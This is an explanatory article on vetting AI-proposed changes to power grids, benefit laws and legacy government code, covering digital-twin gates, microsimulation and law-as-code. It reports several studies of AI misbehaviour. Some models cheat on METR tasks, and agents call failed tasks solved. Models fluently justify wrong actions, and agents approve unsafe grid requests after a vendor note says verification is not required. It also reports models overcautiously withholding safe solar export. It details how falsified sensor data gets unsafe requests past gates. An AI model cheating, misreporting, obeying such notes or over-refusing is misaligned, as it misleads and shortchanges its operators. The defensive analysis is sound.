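# Vetting AI-proposed changes to systems that have no safe testing environment

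## Why some systems cannot be tested before they are changed

A staging environment is a copy of a system, close enough to the real one that a team can try a change there without harm. Software teams routinely install a change on the copy first, then move it to the live system, called production, only if nothing breaks. Many systems the public depends on have no faithful copy. Power grids and legal codes have none, and the decades-old programs that run much of government often have only a poor one. The people responsible for such a system have to vet proposed changes by other means. Increasingly, the proposals come from an AI model or from an agent, which is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. A change's proposer is whoever or whatever suggests it, and a gate is a check that the proposal must pass before it takes effect.

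### What the copy has to reproduce

In *Working in pre-production environments*, the UK government tells its digital service teams to test all software in a staging environment that "replicates the production environment as closely as possible". The teams use this copy to explore the service by hand, attack it to find security holes and measure its performance. Their findings apply to the live service only to the extent that the copy matches it, and it needs to match in four respects.

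A realistic test environment has to copy the live system, its current state and its inputs. TechTarget's *staging environment* lists hardware, servers, databases and caches (stores of recently used data), all configured like the live ones. The current state matters as much as the system itself. A change that works on an empty database can fail on one with ten million records, some of them malformed, so teams rehearse a change to a database's structure on a recent snapshot of live data. The rehearsal also shows how long the service will be down and, as Real Python's *staging environment* notes, proves that the team can return to the old version. The inputs need to have the volume and oddities of real traffic.

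The people who react to a system are the hardest part of it to copy for testing. Customers who dislike a new checkout page leave the shop, but testing the page on duplicate servers would not reveal this. Software teams can mostly ignore the problem because the reactions are mild and they can restore the old page within minutes.

### A grid, a law and an old program

A power grid is too large to duplicate for testing, and a piece of it behaves differently in isolation than when connected. Trouble in one place can cut off supply far away within seconds, as it did in the 2025 Iberian blackout. Operators also have to guess at part of the grid's current state. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) describes how the operator of a local distribution network estimates it from sparse measurements, load forecasts, wiring records that are often wrong, and reports that solar installations send through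 their vendors' cloud services.

Xia's study also gives an example of an ordinary change. At midday, solar installations push so much power into a local line that its voltage rises, so the operator caps their exports. The operator then receives requests from a few of them to lift the cap, and an AI agent proposes to do it. The change is safe if the voltage everywhere on the line stays within 5% of its nominal value afterwards. *TwinGridShield* (2026), a design for a gate on grid agents, includes other everyday proposals, such as redispatch (changing how much each power station generates) and requests to switch a line in or out.

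Utilities are still cautious with AI. They use it mainly to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). One expert told Wilden that most utilities cannot retrace what an AI system read, what it did, or why. The US Department of Energy is nonetheless funding tools that support grid operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

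A law is hard to test before it is changed because nobody can copy the population that lives under it, and people may respond to a rule only when it really binds them. Suppose a housing benefit shrinks as the claimant's earnings rise, and a proposal would slightly raise the level of earnings at which it starts to shrink. An official can work out the new payment for every household on file, but this doesn't show whether claimants will work more hours, whether neighbours who never claimed will now apply, or whether landlords will put up rents. A survey only records what people say they would do. A local trial gets closer, but its participants know it will end, and a rule that applies in one town has little effect on wages or rents across the country.

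A government agency can often install an old program on a second machine, but it may have no one who fully knows what the program does and can tell whether a changed copy works correctly. *Information Technology* (2025), a report by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office, scored 69 old federal systems and picked out the 11 most in need of modernization. Those 11 were between 23 and 60 years old, and eight used outdated programming languages. Both Treasury systems on the list run on languages that fewer and fewer people can maintain: COBOL, a business language that dates from 1959, and assembly code, which instructs the processor almost directly.

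Agencies also have to keep decades of federal laws and regulations in this code, as Naik and Brunelle of the research organisation MITRE point out in *Legacy IT Modernization with AI*. A strange-looking line may therefore be a mistake, or it may implement a legal exemption that still applies, and often nobody wrote down which. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, by the AI company Mistral, describes 40,000 lines of Fortran at a European energy operator with no test suite and no central documentation. IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) describes Croatian government systems from the early 1990s that depended on what individual staff happened to know. Both companies sell ways to modernise such systems, so they have a reason to exaggerate the problems, but the auditors' findings are consistent with their accounts.

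One ordinary change is to translate the routine that computes interest on a late tax payment into a modern programming language. To check the new routine, engineers need a reference output, an answer known or assumed to be right. Usually the only one available is the old program's output, mistakes included. The routine is also not isolated. Many processes at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) use the output of its old taxpayer-data system, according to the GAO description in National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*.

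### Testability is a matter of degree

Parts of all three systems can be tested. Engineers can run the interest routine on thousands of past cases, and officials can check the benefit arithmetic to the penny. The grid operator can even run a small live experiment. Xia proposes a "bounded probe", in which the operator grants a quarter or half of the requested solar export, reads the voltage at a few meters, and compares the rise with the prediction before granting the rest. The probe must itself be safe, so Xia sizes it to stay within limits even if the line responds one and a half times as strongly as predicted.

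Government advice on industrial control systems follows the same progression. The American and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and agencies in five other countries advise operators who bring AI into such systems to start with quick, crude tests on purpose-built equipment, then move to more realistic set-ups, including ones with real hardware in the test loop, and then test further in production. They qualify their advice to use test infrastructure with "if possible". It is therefore useful to ask which of a proposal's effects have been tested and which have only been predicted.

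### What vetting has to establish

When a full trial is impossible, reviewers have to estimate the likely effect of the change, its worst plausible effect, and the harm of leaving the system as it is. The likely and worst effects can differ greatly. If the rewritten interest routine is sound, taxpayers will notice nothing, but if it mishandles some rare kind of account, the agency may send out wrong bills for months before anyone sees a pattern. An average over all cases almost completely hides that second possibility.

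Leaving a system unchanged can also do harm, which is easy to overlook because no one has to approve inaction. Seven of the 11 systems on GAO's list run with known security weaknesses, and the US government spends over $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. A strict gate can do harm too, by rejecting safe requests. The one Xia designed rejected 22% of them in its test. Those requests were deliberately close to the voltage limit, so the share should be lower in everyday use, but each such rejection needlessly wastes solar power.

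### The substitutes for a staging environment

Simulation means running a model of the system instead of the system itself. For a grid, this is a network twin, a computer model that takes in current measurements and predicts the effect of an action. For a tax or benefit, it is usually a microsimulation, which applies the proposed rule to records of many individual households and adds up the results.

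Shadow running means feeding a new system real inputs and recording its outputs without acting on them. In a parallel run, engineers shadow-run a replacement system and compare its outputs, case by case, with those of the existing system. The interest routine is a natural candidate for a parallel run.

In a staged rollout, the team applies the change to a small part of the system and extends it if no harm appears. For the people in that part, the change is already real, so their chances of recovering from any harm matter. Reversibility is how far the system and the people affected can be restored to their earlier condition. If an effect cannot be undone, a compensating action, such as a refund, may offset it. In human review, a person with the authority to refuse the change examines the proposal and the evidence for it.

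### What differs when the proposer is an AI

All these methods are older than AI models, and people designed them for human proposers. AI proposers can do good work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google showing that AI writes 75% or more of their new code in late 2026. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models mostly pass the company's test of translating COBOL. The trouble comes from four other differences between AI and human proposers.

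AI systems propose changes in bulk, whereas a human engineer spends days on each change, which alone keeps the review queue short. Friesen (2026) reported in *What Alberta found when it pointed 50 agents at its own code* that the government of Alberta had already set 50 agents to work on its code, and US officials built a tool called SweetREX to pick out federal regulations for deletion. The number of reviewers does not grow at the same rate as the number of proposals. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen.

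The proposals may also have been selected because they scored well on the check. An agent can write a hundred versions of a change, run each through the simulator and submit the one that scores best, which may have done so only because it happened to benefit from a flaw in the simulator. Some models go further and cheat. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated the length of the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR trusts neither number as a measure of ability, but the gap shows how much a result can depend on whether cheating gets past the check.

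The AI that proposes a change and the system that checks it may share evidence or blind spots. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when several checks fail together because they share a source of error. In Xia's grid, the agent and the gate relied on the same reports from the solar installations. When an attacker carefully falsified those reports, a gate built on a network twin approved 95% of the unsafe requests, even though it screened its data for errors.

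Having a different company's model check a proposed change helps less than one would hope. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time on the main test, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Judging responses differs from judging grid actions, so the figure may not carry over. Models judging grid actions would probably still share errors more often than if their errors were independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported that more accurate models share more of their errors.

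The remaining difference is that a model's fluent justification is weak evidence that it is right. A vague or halting explanation from a human colleague is a useful warning, but models rarely give one. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) asked three older language models to explain an automated agent's actions in 20 cases where the action was demonstrably wrong. Two of the models each fluently justified the action in 16 cases, and the third did so in 19. The megawatt figures and forecasts they cited were correct, so a reviewer who checked only those would have found no errors. The coding company Factory found a similar problem in work on old software. In 97% of the failures on its *Legacy-Bench*, also with older models, the agent considered the task solved.

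Explanations of this kind also sway the checker. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 AI judges a picture, a question and an answer, with or without a short justification. When a justification was included, the judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often on average. They also accepted more of the right answers, and their ability to tell the two apart did not clearly change. The justifications made the judges more lenient overall, although two of the 14 rejected more of the wrong answers when given one.

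People may do little better. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The study and the difference are both small, but there is no sign that the reasoning helped. The AI raters in the same study were helped by justifications rewritten with outside information, such as an external fact-check or the model's other attempts at the same problem.

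## Simulating a change to a power grid

Grid engineers have tested changes on computer models for decades. A simulation gate runs every command from an AI agent on such a model, called the network twin, and releases the command to the grid's controls only if the twin stays within its limits.

### From a request to a decision

An operator deciding whether to let solar installations export more power needs to know the line's present state before predicting the effect. That state is the voltage at every point and the power flowing between points. Xia's test network has only a few sensors, which measure voltage at the substation and a few voltage regulators, and power flow at four switches. The solar installations also report their own output and voltage. Demand forecasts fill the gaps, but they are typically off by about 30%.

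A calculation called state estimation turns this patchwork into one consistent picture. It searches for the set of voltages that makes the following sum, taken over all the readings, as small as possible:

((reading − value the model implies) ÷ typical error of that reading)²

A meter with half the typical error of another therefore counts four times as much. The program then checks the remaining differences, called residuals, and flags the data as bad if they are larger than ordinary meter error can explain.

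Next, the gate applies the proposed action to the twin and solves the power flow, which means working out how electricity would spread through the network after the change. The gate in *TwinGridShield* uses the simplest method, DC power flow. Despite the name, engineers use it for ordinary alternating-current grids. It ignores losses and treats every voltage as normal, so the power on a line depends on only two things:

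flow = (angle at one end − angle at the other end) ÷ reactance

The angle measures how far the alternating voltage at one point runs ahead of the voltage elsewhere, and reactance is the line's opposition to alternating current. The solver finds the angles at which the power entering each junction equals the power leaving it. The equations are linear, so it can solve them in one pass. But the method doesn't include voltage levels, so the operator can't use it to check whether the solar exports are safe. Xia's twin does that check by solving the full alternating-current equations through repeated approximation.

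The gate then compares the results with the limits on its list, such as the maximum voltage at each point or the maximum power on each line. If the twin stays within all of them, the command goes to the equipment. Otherwise the gate blocks the command and refers it to a human operator.

### Surviving the loss of one element

A transmission grid, which carries bulk power over long distances, needs a stricter test because lines and generators fail without warning. Its operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one of the N elements in service. To apply the rule, a gate removes each line, transformer and generator from the twin in turn, solves the power flow after each removal, and refuses the action if any result breaks a limit.

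Suppose two identical lines run side by side to a city and carry 45 MW each. An agent proposes to shift generation so that each will carry 55 MW. In the model, each line is rated at 120 MW. If one line fails, the other has to carry the full 110 MW, which is within its rating, so the change passes the gate.

Suppose the true rating is 20% lower, at 96 MW. Heat usually limits how much power a line can carry, so this could happen on a hot, still day if the model uses a rating for cooler weather. If one line failed, the other would be 14 MW over its limit and could overheat and disconnect too, leaving the city without either line. Before the change, either line could have carried the combined 90 MW alone. The agent's action has removed the city's protection against a single failure, and the problem would not be visible until a line failed.

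The gate in *TwinGridShield* does not run this test, which its author leaves to future work. Even with the line's correct rating of 96 MW, the gate would compare 55 MW with that rating and approve the action. Computing time is hardly an obstacle on a small network. The test grid has 20 branches (lines and transformers) and five generators, so a full N-1 test would add 25 power flows, which would take about 5 milliseconds at the study's median speed of 0.18 milliseconds per check.

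### A guarantee with three assumptions

Under the release rule in *TwinGridShield*, a command must be well formed and the twin must predict a safe state afterwards. A well-formed command names real equipment and gives values in the allowed range. In a safe state, the network is still in one piece, every branch and generator is within its limits, and the operator has not cut off too many customers, with a separate cap for critical ones.

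The paper proves that no released command can take the grid outside the safe set, provided that three assumptions hold:

1. Every command passes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only commands that the gate has released.
3. The twin exactly predicts every quantity that the limits refer to.

The proof is short. The gate releases a command only when the predicted state is safe, and under the third assumption the predicted state matches the real one.

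Good software can do much to secure the first two assumptions. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a control layer between language models and a twin of the Greek transmission grid. The models could only choose from a list of approved tools, and any action with side effects needed an operator's approval. These rules held in all 1,416 runs with four models, including runs with hostile inputs, and enforcing them took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. Without the layer, the same model went ahead unapproved in all 45 runs that required approval. The layer does not check whether the twin matches the real grid.

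That is the third assumption, and the main result in *TwinGridShield* depends on it. *TwinGridShield* replaced the AI agent with a random generator, which proposed an unsafe action in 421 of 500 trials (84%). The gate released none of these. However, the gate used the same model, ratings and limits that had been used to label the proposals safe or unsafe, so the paper treats this result as proof that the software follows its own rule.

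A second, more informative experiment kept the gate's original model but altered the grid that determined whether each action was safe. When the true load at each point differed from the measured load by up to 20% in either direction, the gate accepted 5.63% of the unsafe actions. When every true line rating was 20% below the modelled one, it accepted 30.09%. The load errors did less damage because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out, whereas every overstated rating made the gate more likely to approve an action.

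A 20% error on every line at once is a harsh assumption, and a well-run utility should do better. But the gate accepted 10.24% of unsafe actions even when the true ratings were only 5% lower. The generator also did not seek out actions that exploit the errors, as an agent that submits only its best-scoring action might.

### When the gate and the agent share false evidence

Xia simulated two grids so that no model would be used to check its own results. One served as the real grid and was hidden from the gate and the agent. The other was the operator's twin, built separately using the operator's records. Both represented a standard test network with 123 junctions, to which Xia added 26 solar installations with a combined capacity of 8.13 MW.

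The study covered 1,654 cases, each involving requests from two to five installations to export more power around midday. Xia chose the amounts so that the highest true voltage would be either just below the limit of 5% above nominal or up to 1.5 percentage points over it. With accurate data, an ordinary twin gate did well on these close calls, approving 3% of the unsafe requests and refusing 3% of the safe ones. None of the unsafe requests it approved would have pushed the voltage more than half a percentage point over the limit.

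The attacker who got 95% of unsafe requests past this gate made small, mutually consistent changes to the solar installations' reports, so that the estimated voltages were too low. Tests for bad data flag readings that are inconsistent with others, and there were few other meters near the installations for comparison. The table compares the gate with several attempted remedies.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused with accurate data |
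|---|---|---|
| Twin with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Twin, plus repeat readings from the solar installations | 94% | 3% |
| Twin, plus a comparison of its estimate with independent meters | 58% | 4% |
| Twin, plus the safety sum redone from independent meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| Same, plus a small live trial of the action | 3.1% | 22% |

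Safety margins are a poor remedy here because an attacker who knows the margin can keep the attack just inside it. Querying the installations again is useless because the attacker will repeat the false response.

Customers' smart meters were the independent source because the attacker could not alter them. A gate that compared their readings with the estimate and raised an alarm when the two disagreed missed the attack, because the attacker kept the distortion small enough to pass for meter error. The better gate ignored the estimated voltage and checked whether the meter reading plus the predicted rise stayed within the limit. Suppose the twin puts the voltage at 3.0% above nominal and predicts a rise of 1.5 points. The total of 4.5% is within the limit. If the meter shows 4.1%, the total is 5.6% and the gate rejects the change.

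Feeding the same meter readings into the state estimation helped less, because the false reports outweighed them. With both methods tuned to refuse about 10% of safe requests, the estimator approved 31.9% of the unsafe requests and the direct sum approved 8.4%. When Xia set the estimator to treat all the solar reports as unreliable, it approved 10.4% of the unsafe requests, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct sum's rate. This requires the operator to know beforehand which source to suspect.

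The drawback of the direct sum is that it rejects some safe requests. It rejected 56% of those within a quarter of a percentage point of the limit, but only 1% of those furthest from it, which were between three quarters of a point and a full point away.

This gate still took one number from the twin, the predicted rise, and an attacker who knew this could distort it. On a fresh set of cases, such an attacker got 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia removed most of this weakness by calculating the rise from the export caps the operator had set instead of the installations' reported output. After that, attacks aimed at the gate succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 78% for attacks aimed at the estimator that used the same meters. The attacker searched a fixed set of strategies, so a more inventive one might succeed more often.

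The grid's records can be wrong even without an attack. Local networks usually have three live wires, called phases, and most homes connect to just one. When the records put a solar installation on the wrong phase, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests, and the gate with independent meters and a live trial approved 12%. The meters helped less here because their phase labels come from the same faulty records. Adding more meters labelled from those records would not fix this common-cause failure.

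### What the language models did

The gate results hold for any proposer, since every gate evaluated the same requests. Xia also tested three language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in the proposer's role. The models could run the state estimation, get a prediction from the twin, read customers' meters and apply part of a request as a trial before they approved, reduced, rejected or escalated the request.

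The three models caused no violations in 174 attempts, even without a gate to stop them. They usually chose to read the meters, noticed voltages above the estimate, and cut back or refused the request. A simple script that trusted the estimate carried out every unsafe request under attack. Xia had expected the models to fail as the ordinary gate did, because their tools exposed the same estimate and the same twin.

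The models were less reliable in runs where the request came with a note from the company managing the solar installations, stating that verification was not required. Haiku then approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong place. Opus ignored the note. When Xia applied the independent-meter gate to the models' decisions, it stopped all three approvals.

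The models were also too cautious. When the data was accurate and the requests were safe, they allowed only 68% to 76% of the extra export, whereas the trusting script paired with the independent-meter gate allowed 96%. An operator who relied on the models' judgment would waste more solar power than one who paired a careless proposer with a good gate.

In a further experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. When its use was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because the gate had wrongly passed nearly all the remaining ones. A compulsory gate therefore protects against an agent occasionally skipping the check, but not against the gate's own errors. These are small tests with one family of models and an attacker who did not adapt to the agents. Shadow running in a control room can test agents under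 real operating conditions.

### How well models match real grids

In both gate studies, the researcher decided how wrong the twin would be. Engineers on a real grid often don't learn how wrong their model is until after a disturbance.

Much of the trouble comes from inverters, the electronic converters that connect solar plants, batteries and most modern wind farms to the grid. A plant should keep supplying power when a fault makes the voltage dip for a fraction of a second, but whether it does depends largely on the inverter's software and settings. In June 2022, a fault at a power station near Odessa, Texas, led to the loss of about 2,500 MW of generation, roughly two thirds of it solar. Many of the solar plants were undamaged and some were far from the fault. An N-1 study with the wrong inverter settings in its model would have removed the faulty element and shown those plants still running.

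Odessa was part of a pattern. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grids of the United States and Canada. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), an alert at its highest level, counts more than 15,000 MW of unexpected losses in major events since 2016. Planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards. The failure to reproduce them is more worrying, because by then the engineers knew what they were looking for.

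A month earlier, NERC (2025) had published a comparison of data for 150 inverter-based plants that helps to explain why. For one key setting, the voltage at which a plant switches into ride-through mode, the value in the model of the whole interconnected grid matched the value reported from the field at only 27% of plants. Simpler settings matched more often. The models were right 87% of the time about whether a plant adjusts its output when the grid's frequency changes. Some mismatches may be reporting errors, because the field values came from the plants' owners, many of whom struggled to find them. An operator building a twin would still have to rely on the same information.

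Older power stations were easier to model because large spinning machines follow well-understood physics. MRO, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC, explains in *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* that inverter manufacturers lacked adequate specifications of what the wider system needed, and that the models did not reflect how the equipment actually behaved. Settings can also change after engineers have checked a model. The NERC alert tells plant owners to make sure that software updates do not reset controls to their factory values, and tells grid planners to compare each plant's model with its performance in the field.

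Companies face no penalty for ignoring these actions, although they had to report their progress by August 2025. Binding rules are arriving more slowly. According to ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026), from the Texas grid operator's working group on inverters, federal regulators approved a ride-through standard in July 2025, to take effect in October 2026, and told NERC to reopen parts of it. In March 2026, regulators were still reviewing the standards for checking models that NERC had sent them in November 2025, and NERC was still drafting the standards for the studies that use those models.

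Texas shows some signs of improvement. ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026) reports that every ride-through event in 2025 was below 500 MW, far smaller than the Odessa loss. One year of smaller events on one grid could be luck, and does not prove that the models have become accurate. The minutes also list a familiar kind of fault, in which plant controllers mismeasured the frequency during a disturbance and held back turbines and inverters.

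A 49-member expert panel blamed the Iberian blackout of April 2025 on a combination of factors, including oscillations, generators disconnecting, and gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the panel's final report. Reactive power is the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Operators raise or lower the voltage by having equipment supply or absorb it.

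The panel's simulations after the event showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, Power Magazine reports. Beforehand, operators had no real-time measure of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine. A twin in the control room that morning would have lacked the same information. If its model had been built on the assumption that generators were supplying what was needed, its prediction would have been too optimistic.

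A gate that uses a DC power flow could not have predicted this failure even with perfect data, because a DC power flow leaves out voltage levels and reactive power. An alternating-current model of a single moment would have captured more, but it still leaves out oscillations and the order in which equipment disconnects. The whole cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. Enlit World reports that the panel advised operators to keep enough fast-acting reactive reserves to cope with sudden voltage changes. These reserves help even when the model has failed to predict the change.

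### Where simulation still earns its place

Despite these failures, simulation can quickly filter out many bad actions. In *TwinGridShield*, a command-format check stopped none of the 421 unsafe proposals, and a filter for suspicious wording let 210 through. The digital twin, which took well under a millisecond to check each action, stopped all 421 when its model was accurate. If every rating in the model had been 20% too high, it would still have caught about 70% of unsafe actions.

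The gate also gives a reason for each refusal, which an operator can check. Across the whole test, it blocked 461 commands, 330 because the action would have overloaded a branch and 66 because it would have cut off part of the network. Overstated ratings do not affect predictions that an action will cut off part of the network, because these require only a correct map of which lines are connected.

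An approval deserves less trust, particularly when the predicted result is close to a limit. Xia suggests reserving the independent meters for those requests, since reading them on demand takes minutes. An operator who does this should define "close" broadly, because an attacker who can shift the estimate can also make a dangerous request appear well within the limit. Even a gate that required a 1% margin approved 22% of unsafe requests under attack. Checking a random sample of the remaining requests as well would make that tactic riskier for the attacker and would require a few extra meter readings.

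## Simulating a change to a law or a benefit

People can change what they do in response to a new rule, so a model of a tax or benefit change has to cover both the arithmetic of the rule and people's reactions to it. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, makes the same split in its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), separating a policy's direct effects on the public finances from the indirect effects that arise when the policy alters economic activity.

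### From household records to a total

Microsimulation begins with records of individual households. EUROMOD, a model that covers all 27 EU member states, takes them from a survey of each household's make-up, jobs and income before tax. The European Commission's *EUROMOD* describes how analysts first scale the incomes from the survey year to the year they want to study, while teams of national experts supply that year's rules. The program then calculates what taxes each household owes, what benefits it can claim and what income it has left. Some benefits depend on facts missing from the survey, such as how long someone has paid into a pension scheme. For those benefits, EUROMOD normally uses the amount the household reported.

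To test a reform, an analyst alters the rules and runs the old and new versions on the same households. OpenFisca's *Reforms* describes this procedure for OpenFisca, an open-source system for coding tax and benefit rules. Because a survey covers only a sample of the population, each household has a weight, which is the number of real households it represents. The saving from a benefit cut is the sum, over all households in the sample, of:

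weight × (benefit under the old rule − benefit under the new rule)

Suppose a benefit pays €500 a year to households that earn up to €20,000, and an AI agent proposes lowering the limit to €18,000. A tiny survey might contain these four households:

| Earnings | Weight | Benefit now | Benefit after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €15,000 | 900 | €500 | €500 | €0 |
| €18,400 | 60 | €500 | €0 | €30,000 |
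| €19,500 | 40 | €500 | €0 | €20,000 |
| €25,000 | 700 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The change removes the benefit from 100 claimants and saves €50,000. Economists call this a static estimate because it assumes everyone keeps earning the same amount as before.

Microsimulation is also good for finding how a change to one rule affects the result of another. *From Paris*, an article on the simulator LexImpact, gives the example of a rise in a social contribution that lowers someone's income tax. French members of parliament can use LexImpact, which is built on OpenFisca, to test their own amendments instead of waiting weeks for a government estimate.

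Analysts can check the arithmetic thoroughly. The European Commission tests EUROMOD on individual cases and compares its totals with official statistics. PolicyEngine, a newer system, checks its American calculations against the established tax calculator TAXSIM and a rules database at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Such comparisons catch one team's coding errors, but not a misreading of the law that all the teams share.

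The static estimate also depends on who claims. EUROMOD usually assumes that every household claims the benefits it is entitled to, although some of its country models correct for this. If a quarter of the 100 households had never claimed, the real saving would be €37,500.

### When people respond to the rule

Now suppose claimants pay 20% tax on their last euros of earnings and can choose how much they work. A household on €18,400 can stay within the new limit by earning €400 less. It would lose €320 in take-home pay but keep a €500 benefit. A household on €19,500 would have to give up €1,200 in take-home pay to keep the same €500, so it has no financial reason to cut its earnings.

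If all 60 households in the first group reduce their earnings, they keep the benefit, and the government saves only 40 × €500 = €20,000. It also loses €80 in tax from each of the 60, or €4,800. The net saving is €15,200, less than a third of the static estimate.

This change in earnings is a behavioural response, and static models leave it out by design. OpenFisca warns users that its software can estimate how much a universal basic income would add to household incomes, but not how much more people would then spend.

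Some models add behavioural responses using elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity reacts to another. If working hours have an elasticity of 0.1 with respect to take-home pay, a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces hours by about 1%. The UK version of PolicyEngine uses elasticities from the Office for Budget Responsibility and models both how many hours people work and whether they work at all.

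Analysts estimate elasticities from past behaviour, but a relationship estimated under an old policy can change under a new one, because people's habits are partly a response to the policy they live under. This objection is called the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, who made it in 1976 against the large economic models that governments then used to choose policies. Some of these models relied on a past pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. If a government deliberately raised inflation to reduce unemployment, firms and workers would come to expect higher prices, and the pattern would break down.

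The same thing could happen with the €500 benefit. An analyst might look for households that had cut their earnings to stay under the old €20,000 limit and find hardly any, because few jobs paid slightly more than that. Applying this low rate to the new limit would give an estimated saving close to €50,000. But if many part-time jobs pay just over €18,000, far more people will have a reason to cut their earnings.

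The household records can at least limit the guesswork. With a 20% tax, a household gains by reducing its earnings to keep a €500 benefit only if it is less than €625 over the limit (€500 ÷ 0.8). An analyst can count those households without any theory of past behaviour. The count would still miss people who found another way to stay eligible, such as taking part of their pay in cash.

### Writing the law as a program

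All these calculations assume that a programmer has translated the statute correctly. "Law as code" means writing a statute as an executable program that a lawyer can check against the text. The main example is Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented in 2021. They designed it around the way statutes often state a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes pages away.

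US tax law, for instance, lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their taxable income. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for many married couples. In most programming languages, the programmer has to rearrange these rules so that the program tests for the exception first, but in Catala the programmer writes each rule next to the paragraph it comes from. If two exceptions apply to the same case and neither has priority, the program stops and reports a conflict.

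Translating real statutes in this way has exposed errors. When Merigoux and colleagues coded French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation. Later work on French housing benefits revealed several ambiguities in calculations with dates. For example, a period of one month from 31 January could end on the last day of February or on 1 March, and a claimant's entitlement may depend on which date the software uses.

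A government could use the same method to vet an amendment before it passes, by running the coded text on thousands of invented households and looking for absurd results. But if one AI model both drafted and coded the amendment, the same misunderstanding could appear in the text and the code, so someone else should compare the two.

Much of the law depends on judgment rather than calculation. US tax law sets interest on late payments by a formula, but it waives the late-payment penalty if the taxpayer had "reasonable cause". Legislators can't list every illness, flood or piece of bad advice that might qualify, so they use words like "reasonable" to let officials and courts deal with cases nobody foresaw. A program can take an official's yes or no as an input and calculate the rest. But to simulate a change from "reasonable cause" to "exceptional circumstances", an analyst would have to predict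 how officials and judges will read the new words, and their reading is a behavioural response too.

### How accurate policy forecasts have been

The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, is an unusually good test of this kind of simulation. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the staff of a congressional tax committee forecast the law's costs for Congress, and the CBO later compared the forecasts with what happened. The CBO's model is a microsimulation with behavioural responses, based on research into how individuals and employers react to the price of insurance.

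The comparison covered two large costs: subsidies for private insurance bought through new online marketplaces, and spending on people who became eligible for Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The first forecast dates from the law's passage, and the second forecast followed a Supreme Court ruling that let states opt out of the Medicaid expansion.

| Forecast | Error for 2014 and 2015 combined | Error for 2016 |
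|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | 14% too high | 43% too high |
| May 2013 | 14% too low | 29% too high |

CBO attributes the errors mostly to the economy and to how people and employers responded, and less to later court rulings and changes in the law. Three more years of information did not make the forecast for 2014 and 2015 more accurate.

The forecasts of insurance coverage were much better. CBO predicted in 2010 that 92% of people under 65 would have insurance in 2016, and in 2013 it predicted 89%. The actual figure was 90%, according to a national survey. Anyone who relies on a model should therefore check its record on the quantity that matters to the decision.

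A total can also mask errors in its parts. *The CBO's Crystal Ball* (Glied, Arora and Solis-Roman, 2015) found that CBO had overestimated marketplace enrolment by 30% and underestimated Medicaid enrolment by about 14%. These errors partly cancel out when an analyst adds up the costs of the two programmes. According to the paper, the marketplace estimate would have been within 18% of the true figure if CBO had known the incomes and health-care prices of 2014, so a good part of the error came from the economic forecasts fed into the model. CBO still did better than many other forecasters.

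A reviewer often needs only the difference in cost between two versions of a rule, which may be easier to estimate than the total cost of either. Suppose a benefit costs €1,000,000 under the old rule and €950,000 under the new one, but the survey used in the model misses 10% of claimants. The model would estimate €900,000 and €855,000. Both totals are about €100,000 too low, but the estimated saving of €45,000 is only €5,000 too low. The estimated saving is less reliable if the survey mainly misses people close to the new limit.

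An experiment described by the US National Academies did not settle whether real models benefit in this way. The researchers simulated only one change in welfare law. They would have liked to try others, such as a national minimum benefit, but noted that they could not have compared those results with reality because Congress had not enacted the policies.

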